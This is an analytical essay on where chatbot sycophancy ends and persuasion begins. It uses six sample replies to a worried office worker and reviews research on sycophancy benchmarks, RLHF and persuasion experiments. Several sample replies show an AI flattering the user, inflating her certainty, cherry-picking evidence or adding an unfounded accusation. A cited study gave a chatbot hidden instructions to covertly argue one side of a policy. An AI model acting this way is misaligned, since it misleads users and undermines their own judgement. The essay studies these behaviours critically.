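# Where sycophantic validation ends and persuasion begins

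## Agreement, sycophancy and persuasion: the terms and six sample replies

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to support a user's views or self-image more than the evidence justifies. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on vast amounts of text. Developers then train the models further to give answers people like. Most researchers have studied sycophancy as a problem of accuracy, where the model agrees with a user's mistake. But someone can also bring a half-formed suspicion to a chatbot, have it confirmed, and leave more certain of it, even though the chatbot started with no position. Whether this counts as persuasion is disputed.

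### One message, six replies

Suppose an office worker writes to a chatbot, "I think my manager is trying to push me out, but I'm not sure," and pastes in a few months of emails. The emails show that the manager cancelled her last two one-to-one meetings and gave one of her projects to a colleague. They also show that the manager put her forward for a pay rise in the spring, and has been cancelling meetings with the whole team since a reorganisation began. Here are six answers she might get.

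1. "That sounds like a stressful thing to carry around at work. Do you want to go through what has happened?"
2. "I think you're right about your manager."
3. "There's no doubt about it. Your manager is pushing you out."
4. "I think you're right. Your manager cancelled your last two one-to-ones and gave your project to someone else."
5. "I think you're right, and your manager is probably building a file to justify firing you. See a lawyer before your next review."
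6. "You should leave this job now. People who wait to be pushed negotiate from a weak position, and employers are hiring for your skills."

Reply 6 comes from a version of the chatbot that a recruitment firm runs and has instructed to talk users into changing jobs. The industry calls the firm an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on another company's model and gives the model standing instructions. The conclusion the firm wants users to reach is an assigned position.

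Her belief is the claim she takes to be true or likely, here that the manager wants her gone. Her confidence is how likely she thinks it is, and "I'm not sure" suggests something not far above even odds. Extremity depends on which claim she holds, however firmly she holds it. "My manager wouldn't mind if I left" is mild and "my manager is out to wreck my career" is extreme, but she could be certain of the first or only briefly entertain the second. Belief amplification is a rise in either confidence or extremity. Reply 3 encourages more confidence in the claim she came with, while Reply 5 introduces a more extreme claim that involves a file and a planned dismissal.

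Validation means telling a person that a belief, a feeling or an action is right or understandable, with or without reasons. Reply 1 validates only a feeling, while reply 2 validates the belief. The two are easy to confuse, and *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes them. In its running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A model can fail by explaining that a missed deadline does not prove intent while ignoring the team lead's frustration, or by acknowledging the frustration and agreeing that the colleague did it deliberately. The benchmark scores these failures separately.

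Pulipaka and colleagues ran eight recent models through conversations in which a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios meant to provoke it, and seven of the eight seldom mishandled the user's feelings. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% on sycophancy but rose from 5.5% to 41.8% on handling feelings. A third prompt, written to address both problems, brought the same model's sycophancy rate down to 24.9% with no rise in coldness, so some of the sympathy in reply 1 seems separable from the agreement in reply 2. The researchers tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules and, where possible, picked scenarios in which another model had already failed, so the percentages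 don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

### When agreement becomes sycophancy

In reply 2, "I think you're right" would be the honest answer if the emails had contained a message from the manager asking personnel how to get rid of her. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-assessment, the model must move toward it, and the move must compromise accuracy, independent judgement or needed correction. The third condition is met if a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have told the user something materially different. Such an adviser would surely have mentioned the pay rise and the team-wide cancellations in the emails, so replies 2 to 5 all fail the test. Reply 1 passes as an opening, but an adviser who said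 nothing more would also be withholding something.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a similar rule to measure inappropriate agreement. They first label the user's claim (valid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable and so on), then rate the model's answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). They count agreement as a fault only where the claim called for correction or qualification. When they put 3,298 test messages to 14 older models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% for users who signalled that they did not want to be contradicted and 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. The office worker's "but I'm not sure" puts her nearer the second group. However, the scale can't distinguish between replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, because all four endorse her suspicion outright and would score 6.

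The rules in *FIGS* do separate them. One requires a model to weigh evidence for and against by the same standard, which reply 4 does not do. Others cover blame beyond what the facts support, invented mistreatment, and advice out of proportion to the evidence, and reply 5 could be faulted under each. In the runs with ordinary prompts, the most common failure was giving way to pressure, which happened in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average. Models treated evidence one-sidedly in 18% and gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%. Of the failures, 94% came after the model's first answer, so a single exchange like the one with the office worker probably shows fewer failures than a longer conversation would.

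None of these definitions includes a motive, which is where the technical term differs from the ordinary word. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected entries from five popular dictionaries and found self-gain and insincerity to be recurring themes. Merriam-Webster defines a sycophant as a "servile self-seeking flatterer", and in the Cambridge entry the flatterer usually wants some advantage from the rich or powerful. (The Greek original meant a false accuser in classical Athens.) Some early writing on AI safety kept the motive, but most researchers now treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, mainly because they cannot observe intent directly.

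People who read chatbot conversations seem less willing to ignore motive. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read such conversations and rate the chatbot, and produced an eight-item scale covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Two of the items kept after statistical testing ask whether the chatbot seemed eager to please and whether it put getting into the user's good graces first. Answers to these items are judgements about the chatbot's motives, and they show how it came across, not whether it had any. Items on sincerity behaved erratically and the researchers removed them. People also tended to find the chatbots they rated as more sycophantic more empathetic, and *FIGS* tries to separate these two qualities.

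### What researchers count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the field uses the word "sycophancy". It reviews 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and classifies the behaviours in two ways. The first is whether the model defers to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (traits or feelings). The second is whether it does so explicitly, through open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers dealt with each combination. Many papers appear in more than one cell.

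| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and interpretations | Person: traits and abilities | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The field has mostly studied models that give in to the user on questions with a right answer. The office worker's message instead offers an interpretation of someone else's conduct that neither she nor the chatbot can check, so reply 2 belongs with explicit agreement on opinions and interpretations. Reply 4 belongs there too, but it adds selective evidence, an implicit behaviour that 16 papers cover. Praise is harder to place in the grid. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that it falls in both halves, because a chatbot can compliment the office worker's intelligence or her reading of the situation.

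A model's ranking can reverse depending on which cell a test covers. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models abandon correct answers under rebuttal, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice. Both rankings may be accurate for what each test measures.

They then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written one of the reviewed papers, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. The group's average ranking of the behaviours was very stable, with a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, so one researcher's ratings are a poor guide to another's.

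On average, the experts gave the highest sycophancy rating, 2.13, to switching from a correct to an incorrect answer when the user pushes back. Selecting information to support the user's opinion scored 1.75, about level with unwarranted praise at 1.74. Expressing confidence that mirrors the user's, whatever the evidence, scored 1.40, and reflecting the user's interpretation without offering other plausible ones scored 1.11. So the experts would on average probably call reply 4 more sycophantic than reply 2, even though everything in reply 4 is true. For behaviour toward the person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit ones, such as a deferential tone or softened feedback, only 0.14, whereas for positions the two averages were nearly equal (1.13 and 1.20). That contrast is somewhat fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers recoded all negative ratings as neutral.

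The survey does not cover two of the six replies. None of its 24 descriptions has a model adding an accusation or a plan that the user never raised, as in reply 5, or arguing a third party's case, as in reply 6. The survey only partly covers reply 3, because the relevant item describes a model matching the user's confidence, and reply 3 expresses more confidence than she did. The annotators could not firmly classify that item as concerning either the position or the person.

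### How training on human ratings can reward agreement

Of the surveyed experts, 88.7% agreed that the main cause of sycophancy is training on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters even slightly favor answers that take the user's side, the reward model can learn that preference, and the adjustment then amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which agreement increases. Let p be the share of the chatbot's answers to a given message that agreed with the user before this training, Δ the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, and β the strength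 of the training. When β is small, the share of agreeing answers changes by about β · p(1 − p) · Δ, so it rises when Δ is positive and falls when Δ is negative. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the chatbot already knows the answer and nearly always gives it. It is largest when the chatbot is equally likely to agree with or correct the user, which may well be roughly the case when it is judging a manager's motives from only a few emails.

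The evidence on how often Δ is positive in practice is mixed. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, in some cases with the words "but I'm really not sure". The models scored agreement higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions and correction higher on most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked directly at human choices in three large datasets. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. For contested claims about moral and interpersonal matters, the category closest to the office worker's, the gaps were 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points. The lean towards agreement seems real, but it is modest and varies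 a good deal with who does the rating. Whether it gives the chatbot, or the company that trained it, anything that deserves to be called a goal is a separate dispute.

### Why replies 2 to 5 are the hard ones

Persuasion has two rival definitions here. The goal-based definition covers communication intended to bring someone to a position the speaker has chosen. The reinforcement-based definition also covers communication that strengthens a position the listener already holds. Neither covers reply 1, which takes no position and doesn't support her suspicion. Reply 6 is persuasion under both definitions because the recruitment firm chose the conclusion before she wrote anything, and it would still be persuasion if leaving turned out to be excellent advice.

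Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, whether or not it is covert. It does not follow the order of the list. Reply 6 need not be manipulative, since it offers reasons that she can examine and reject. Reply 4 is more plausibly manipulative, because she asked for help in weighing the emails and the chatbot gave her only the half that pointed one way. Reply 3 is borderline. If she takes its certainty as a sign that the chatbot has weighed everything, it misleads her about the one thing she was unsure of.

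In the remaining four replies, she supplied the conclusion and the chatbot added something else. Reply 2 added only its agreement. Under the goal-based definition, that isn't persuasion, because nobody was trying to change her view. Under the reinforcement-based definition, it depends on whether she came away surer, and she may not have, particularly if she thinks chatbots agree with everybody. Replies 3 and 4 give her more to go on, a show of certainty in one and true but partial evidence in the other, and experiments with people have begun to test which of these ingredients changes minds. Reply 5 is the hardest to classify under the goal-based definition. She already had the suspicion, but the chatbot brought up the file and the lawyer, so if she books the appointment she will be acting on its idea. Yet no operator had asked for that suggestion, and it is far from clear that anyone intended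 her to see a lawyer.

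## The view that persuasion needs a goal the persuader brings

Under the goal-based definition, replies 2 to 5 may have influenced the office worker, perhaps for the worse, but nobody persuaded her. This definition is close to how communication scholars used the word before chatbots became common, though it may sound like a technicality that suits AI companies.

### Intent in communication theory

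Daniel O'Keefe's book *Persuasion: Theory and Research* (2016) avoids a strict definition, since someone can always find one too broad or too narrow. It looks instead at what the cases nearly everyone would call persuasion have in common. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* sets out the five shared features, which together come close to a definition: "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person has some freedom to refuse. An attitude is one such mental state.

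If reply 4 leaves the office worker more certain that her manager wants her out, it has changed her state of mind through words she was free to ignore. The goal-based view still doesn't count this as persuasion, because no one intended the change. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. If someone says "I persuaded Casey to take the course", listeners assume the speaker was trying to, unless the speaker adds "accidentally".

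In *Persuasion*, Miller and Levine define social influence as creating, changing or reinforcing another person's thoughts, feelings or behaviour. They treat persuasion as a special case, in which someone communicates intentionally and without force, and the other person comes to agree privately rather than just going along. Unintentionally strengthening the office worker's suspicion would therefore be social influence but not persuasion. This distinction excludes only unintended strengthening of a belief, which can be persuasion under the rival definition.

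### Would it have backed the opposite view?

The argument that agreement isn't persuasion can be put in three steps.

1. A persuader has a target position, a conclusion the other person is supposed to reach, and this explains what the persuader says.
2. A sycophant would have backed the opposite view if the user had held it.
3. So no target position explains the sycophant's replies, and the sycophant isn't persuading anyone.

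This view applies to people as well as machines. Suppose a courtier agrees with a king who calls himself a great general. If the king had been in a humble mood and called himself a poor one, the courtier would have agreed just as warmly. The courtier wants to win favour but has no goal about what the king believes. One could object that the courtier means to confirm the king's belief as a way of winning favour. The best answer is probably that the courtier needs the king to notice the agreement, and gains nothing more if the king also becomes more certain.

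Step 2 is a counterfactual test that is easy to try on the six replies. Suppose the office worker had pasted in the same emails but written, "I think my manager is on my side, but I'm not sure." The table gives the answers she might have got if replies 2 to 5 came from a thorough sycophant and reply 6 from the recruitment firm's chatbot.

| Reply | Answer to the opposite message | What stays the same |
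|---|---|---|
| 2 | "I think you're right about your manager." | Every word |
| 3 | "There's no doubt about it. Your manager is on your side." | The certainty |
| 4 | "I think you're right. Your manager put you forward for a pay rise, and is cancelling meetings with the whole team." | The one-sidedness |
| 5 | "I think you're right, and your manager is probably lining you up for promotion. Ask for a bigger project at your next review." | The habit of going further than she did |
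| 6 | "You should leave this job now." | The conclusion |

Reply 2 is the clearest case, because the same sentence would endorse either belief. Reply 4 can reverse its conclusion because the emails contain evidence for both readings, and the chatbot picks the evidence that fits her belief. Only reply 6 would keep its conclusion if her belief changed, because the firm wants her to leave whatever she thinks of her manager.

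Reply 5 gives a mixed result. Her message explains why the chatbot took a negative view of the manager, but it doesn't explain the file or the lawyer. If the chatbot would send any worried employee to a lawyer, it has a fixed recommendation, and reply 5 starts to resemble reply 6. If it exaggerates in whichever direction the user is leaning, it has no goal of its own.

The test can also only rule persuasion out. A chatbot that weighed the emails and told her the manager wanted her out, whichever way she leaned, would have a stable view. A stable view is necessary for a goal but not enough to establish one, because someone who gives an honest opinion when asked isn't necessarily trying to convince the other person.

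### How real chatbots do on the test

The courtier backs any view at all, and researchers have tested in several ways whether chatbots do the same. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the early studies defined sycophancy as an answer that changes with the user's stated view, so in a sense researchers had to run such tests.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows why testing only one side of an opinion misleads. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older model, 25 pairs of opposite opinions, each stated by a user who then asked whether the model agreed. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the reverse about as often, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books. The first result alone would have looked sycophantic. On seven topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with both sides more than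 60% of the time, as a sycophant would. On settled scientific facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it almost never accepted the false side.

Klem and Peters (2026) studied something closer to the office worker's situation in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave each conflict to four chatbots twice, once from each side. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. They counted a chatbot as morally sycophantic when it cleared both narrators of blame. DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3% of the pairs through the developers' programming interface, and in 43% through the consumer website.

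These figures may overstate how often the chatbots simply took the narrator's side. The chatbots had to answer with one of two labels and no explanation, and a chatbot that thought neither person had done much wrong could clear both without contradicting itself. But Klem and Peters chose conflicts in which the forum's readers had cleared one party and the benchmark treats the other as at fault, so leniency is unlikely to fully explain the figures.

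Models are also more likely to switch sides when they were less certain to begin with. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often models change an answer after a user mildly states the opposite opinion. The effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions near the model's tipping point than on questions where it was certain, although the latter still made up about half of the total effect in the most affected models. The office worker's question probably lies near the tipping point, so step 2 is plausible for her. It would be much less plausible for a user who thinks the Earth is flat. The argument therefore has to be made one conversation at a time, and it can't establish that chatbots in general have no positions of their own.

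### Experiments that assign the position

Researchers who measure how persuasive AI is usually choose the conclusion themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people as the targets. In three of them, the researchers chose ten UK policy stances in advance. Each participant rated their agreement with one stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. From the change in rating, the researchers subtracted the change that followed a non-political chat with an AI. The table gives the results in points on the agreement scale.

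| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, the goal was to get people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with a control chat, the AI raised giving by 21.3% of the bonus, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6%. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had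 fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Some participants agreed with the stance before the conversation. If the AI made them agree more strongly, that counted towards its persuasive effect, just as converting an opponent did. This fits the goal-based definition, which depends on who chose the position, not on whether the listener already held it. A participant who favoured a policy and heard more arguments for it could have had much the same experience as the office worker with reply 4. Under this definition, only the participant's case would be persuasion, because the AI had been assigned a stance.

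Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assigned position under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more weeks in one of three groups. For one group, the system prompt contained an extra section headed "Private confidential goals". It told the chatbot to support or oppose universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) and to slip in a sentence or two for its side whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. The chatbot always took the side opposite to the participant's earlier view, or a random side if the participant had been neutral. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued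 against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero. The hidden effect was small partly because the subject never came up in conversation for 40% of that group. After adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues still estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people the arguments reached. The hidden mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. So a chatbot can have an explicit persuasive goal and barely persuade anyone. O'Keefe would count most of the hidden-persuasion conversations as failed attempts, while the goal-based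 definition here counts them as persuasion that had little effect.

The experiment also shows that the counterfactual test needs careful wording. The chatbot argued against whatever view a participant held, so its position did depend on the participant's. A test of whether a chatbot's position changes with the user's would therefore wrongly classify this chatbot as not persuading. The test should be whether the chatbot would have backed the opposite view if the user had held it, which this one would not have done.

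A harder case is a chatbot whose operator instructs it to strengthen whatever the user already believes. It would back either view, like the courtier, but the operator's rule sets a target for every user. It's hard to see how a defender of the goal-based definition could count the instruction to oppose everyone as a goal but not this one. If they can't, step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone, and the argument also needs the premise that nobody set such a rule. Whether training or a company's business model amounts to such a rule is also disputed.

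Researchers' practice of assigning positions shows what the field has measured so far, but it is only weak evidence about what persuasion is. They assign a position because they need a direction in which to measure change. They could instead use the same questionnaire to measure belief amplification, by counting movement further towards the side each participant already favoured.

### Persuasion that nobody intended

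People sometimes change their minds because of someone who wasn't trying to persuade them. A doctor who mentions over dinner that she has given up alcohol may persuade a guest to do the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*, the philosopher J. L. Austin treated persuading as a perlocutionary act, an act that consists in the effects of saying something on another person's thoughts, feelings or actions. The speaker performs the act even if those effects are unintentional, because others can hold the speaker responsible for them. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which ordinary political exchanges with chatbots shifted people's views, and it would be odd if a definition made that evidence irrelevant to AI persuasion.

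Among the examples Worthington uses to illustrate O'Keefe's features, "I persuaded her, but I failed" is a contradiction, whereas "I accidentally persuaded Casey" is only a little surprising. This suggests that persuasion requires success but only normally involves intent, which weakens the examples' support for the goal-based view. O'Keefe can accept this, because features of paradigm cases needn't be present in every case. Gass and Seiter (2004), in *Embracing Divergence*, likewise separate pure from borderline cases of persuasion. A defender of the goal-based view could call replies 2 to 5 borderline, but could then no longer say flatly that agreement isn't persuasion.

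The stricter reply is to call these cases influence without persuasion. Rose (2025), in a textbook chapter also titled *What Is Persuasion?*, gives the usual reason. A student who sees someone asleep on a couch may decide to take a nap, and if that counts as persuasion, it is hard to think of any influence that wouldn't. The example is an objection to defining persuasion by its effects alone. It gives less support to the goal-based view, because a chatbot isn't much like the sleeper. The chatbot's reply is addressed to the office worker and answers her question about the belief that changes. A definition could require a message addressed to the person about that belief, without requiring intent, and still exclude the sleeper.

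So the defender has to explain why intent matters, and one decent explanation is that a persuader who meets resistance looks for another way to the same conclusion. If the office worker tells the recruitment firm's chatbot that she likes her job, it will presumably mention the pay elsewhere, whereas if she tells a sycophant that she may be imagining things, it will probably agree with that too. The two kinds of influence therefore call for different protection, since a user who voices doubts can change what a sycophant says, but a persuader will try to overcome them. This difference does little to protect a user who never has doubts, and a sycophant's influence could harm that user just as much as a persuader's, even if this view doesn't call it persuasion.

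### Inferring a goal nobody can see

The other main objection is that a definition based on intent is useless in practice if no one can tell what a chatbot intends, or whether it intends anything.

People face a version of this problem with one another all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone who bows deeply may be showing respect, suffering from indigestion or looking for a contact lens. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. People usually work out which it is from the circumstances and from what the person does next, since the behaviour alone doesn't settle it. Courts and employers also make these judgements, with more at stake.

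A chatbot's written instructions can show what it is for. Velez and colleagues knew their chatbot's goal because they had written its instructions, but its users found the goal harder to detect when it was concealed. Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it only 0.13 standard deviations higher on whether it seemed to be trying to persuade them, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find a concealed goal. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could give a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more politicised.

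When there are no instructions to read, the counterfactual test can be used instead. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how far a model's agreement shifts when a prompt's wording leans one way and then the other. The calculation makes no reference to the model's goals. In the six models tested, agreement shifted more when the prompt expressed a view more firmly. The shift fell close to zero when a model was made to consider first what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. A large shift is evidence that the model had no target position in that conversation.

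A small shift is harder to interpret. Buchan's model would have told any user that books are better than movies, and quite possibly nobody at the company that built it decided that it should. A defender must either find a person who chose the position or accept that steady steering is enough, whether or not anyone intended it. The second option gives up some of the ordinary meaning of "intent", but it makes the definition testable. To classify reply 5, for example, the office worker could answer that she doesn't want a lawyer and see whether the chatbot drops the idea or gives another reason to call one.

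## The view that strengthening an existing belief is persuasion

Under the reinforcement-based definition, a reply that turns the office worker's suspicion into a conviction has persuaded her, no matter who thought of the idea first. Much of the support for this view comes from older work on speeches, elections and attitudes. Most of those writers assumed that the speaker had a purpose, so their work alone doesn't settle the dispute about chatbots.

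### Miller's three kinds of persuasion

The communication researcher Gerald Miller (not the Miller of Miller and Levine) argued in the 1980 essay *On Being Persuaded* that persuasion includes more than changing people's minds. Miller distinguished three results. A message shapes a response when the listener had none before, as when a new employee who has never thought about trade unions hears the case for joining one. It reinforces a response when it makes an existing one stronger or harder to shift, and it changes a response when it replaces one with another. Responses include actions as well as beliefs, so a union that talks a wavering member into staying has also reinforced a response.

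Textbooks still use this scheme. *A Definition of Persuasion*, a chapter in a public speaking textbook, starts from "creating, reinforcing, or changing people's beliefs or actions" and places the audience on a line that runs in both directions. A listener can move along that line by going from mild to strong agreement as well as by changing sides.

The quoted definition doesn't mention intent, but many others do. Miller wrote of attempts to influence people, and Oxford University Press' *Persuasion and Social Influence* covers only cases where "we consciously, actively intend to alter" what someone thinks or does. So Miller's scheme shows that persuasion can strengthen a belief, but not that strengthening a belief unintentionally is persuasion.

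### Speeches to people who already agree

Philosophers of argument reached a similar position for different reasons. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca wrote in *The New Rhetoric* that argumentation "aims at securing the adherence of those to whom it is addressed". Adherence means accepting a claim, and unlike the validity of a mathematical proof, it comes in degrees. An argument can create adherence or strengthen what the listener already has. They judged an argument effective if it raised adherence enough for the listener to act, or to be ready to act when the time came.

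This led them to take ceremonial speech seriously. Aristotle called it epideictic, and it includes funeral orations and speeches of praise, where nobody in the audience disputes what the speaker says. Older writers had often treated such speeches as displays of skill. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought they were essential, because people can share a value and still fail to act on it when it conflicts with something else they want. Everyone at a memorial service may already admire courage, but the speech can make them more willing to act courageously. *Epideictic As A Condition Of Disagreement* (2014) adds that ceremonial speech helps to create social concord, and that such speech must work well in a democracy if people are to disagree.

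Reply 3 is a little like a ceremonial speech to an audience of one, since it repeats more intensely what the office worker said. But a funeral orator chooses values to praise that the audience shares, while the office worker's claim is about the motives of a particular person who isn't there to answer it.

### What the election studies counted

The best-known evidence that messages mostly reinforce existing opinions comes from the American presidential election of 1940. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the campaign for *The People's Choice*. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, reports that they found "reinforcement, or constancy of opinion" about ten times as common as conversion. A study of the 1948 election in Elmira, New York, found a ratio of nine to one. Klapper concluded from these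 and other studies that the mass media in general "are more likely to reinforce than to change", and applied this conclusion to public taste and delinquency as well as voting.

Klapper's phrase "or constancy of opinion" means that a voter who backed the same candidate at the start and the end of the campaign counts towards the ten, whether the campaign made that voter keener or had no effect. The ratio therefore shows how rarely voters switched sides, but gives little indication of how many became more certain.

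How much persuasion researchers find depends on what they count as an effect. Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, criticised Lazarsfeld's school for looking for short-term, measurable effects on individuals and concluding that the media were not very important in forming public opinion. If strengthening an existing belief counts as persuasion, the elections that school studied could have involved a great deal of persuasion that a count of converts would miss.

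Klapper also explained that reinforcement was so common because people chose what to read and listen to, noticed and remembered what suited them, and belonged to groups that shared their opinions. Much of the reinforcement therefore came from the audience. The office worker doesn't have to look for a newspaper that agrees with her, because a sycophantic chatbot will write something that does, so any strengthening of her belief is easier to trace to the reply.

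### Why certainty matters as well as direction

Psychologists who study attitudes have measured how certain people are of their evaluations separately from whether those evaluations are favourable or unfavourable. Tormala and Rucker (2025) review decades of this work in *Attitudes*. Attitudes that people hold with certainty tend to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour more accurately. People who are certain also tend to examine new information less carefully and are more likely to try to persuade others.

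*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014) describes some of the studies behind these claims. The more certain people were of their attitude to a political candidate, the more likely they were to hold a similar attitude ten or more days later. Undergraduates' attitudes to taking part in psychology experiments predicted whether they took part, and more accurately when the students were certain. According to the review, an advertisement or appeal can also change how certain a person is without changing the attitude itself. A researcher who asked only which side people were on would miss this effect.

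One experiment comes close to testing what a sycophant does. Undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy, and the researchers then told them that most other students agreed with them, or that very few did. Those who heard that most agreed became more certain of their opinion, and in particular that it was correct. This happened even though the researchers weren't promoting a position on the policy, since they gave students this news whatever their opinion was. But a majority of fellow students is probably more convincing than a single chatbot, especially one with a reputation for agreeing.

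Agreement may also lead people to voice more opinions. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, Verplanck had 17 students hold ordinary conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who didn't know they were in an experiment. For ten minutes the student agreed with or paraphrased every statement that began with "I think", "I believe" or a similar phrase. Opinions made up a larger share of all 24 speakers' statements during those ten minutes. In the main groups the median share rose from 32% to 56%, then fell to 33% when the students began to disagree or stopped responding. Tormala and Rucker cite other experiments in which people who repeatedly stated an attitude became more extreme, which suggests that agreement could strengthen beliefs by getting people to state them more often. Verplanck's evidence that agreement draws out opinions is weak, since the students counted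 the opinions themselves as they talked, and nobody measured what the speakers believed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to the office worker. Attitudes are evaluations, whereas she has a belief about what her manager intends. Certainty also doesn't always make an attitude stronger. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) found that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, making one-sided attitudes harder to change but mixed ones easier. If the office worker is still torn about her manager, becoming surer of that mixed view might leave her more open to persuasion. If the reply also removes her doubts, greater certainty should make her view harder to change.

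### From 60% to 95%

Suppose the office worker starts out 60% confident that her manager wants her out, and is 95% confident after an evening with the chatbot. She still believes the same thing. Whether the added confidence changes what she does depends on how bad it would be to act and be wrong.

An action has a benefit of 1 if she is right about the manager and a loss of c if she is wrong. If her confidence that she is right is p, acting is worthwhile on average when p > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p > c/(1 + c). The losses in the table are invented, but their order is realistic.

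| Action | Cost if she is wrong | Confidence needed | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep private notes of meetings | 0.1 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Make a formal complaint | 3 | 75% | No | Yes |
| Resign before the manager can dismiss her | 9 | 90% | No | Yes |

The extra confidence also makes checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose she could find out the truth before deciding whether to complain. At 60% she wouldn't complain without checking, so checking is worth 0.6, the benefit of a justified complaint times the chance that it is justified. At 95% she would complain anyway, with an average gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. Checking would raise that to 0.95, so it is now worth only 0.15 to her, even though she now risks making an unjustified complaint.

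Changing someone's mind can matter less than strengthening a belief they already hold. If she had gone from 40% to 60%, she would have changed sides, but none of the answers in the table would be different. To justify that change, she would need evidence 2.25 times as likely if the manager wanted her out as if the manager didn't, compared with nearly 13 times as likely to justify going from 60% to 95%. A definition of persuasion that counted the first change and ignored the second would be hard to defend.

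Some evidence points the other way. In a study that Tormala and Rucker describe, people rated candidates for the US Congress and later reported how they had voted. Going from slightly against a candidate to slightly in favour made a large difference to the vote, while going from slightly to extremely in favour made little. That makes sense for a vote, which takes little effort and has a tipping point near the middle of the scale. They suggest that an expensive purchase such as a car may instead require an extremely favourable attitude, and resigning from a job seems closer to buying a car than to voting. The study measured how favourable people were, not how certain they were, so it bears on the example only indirectly.

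### Where the extra confidence comes from

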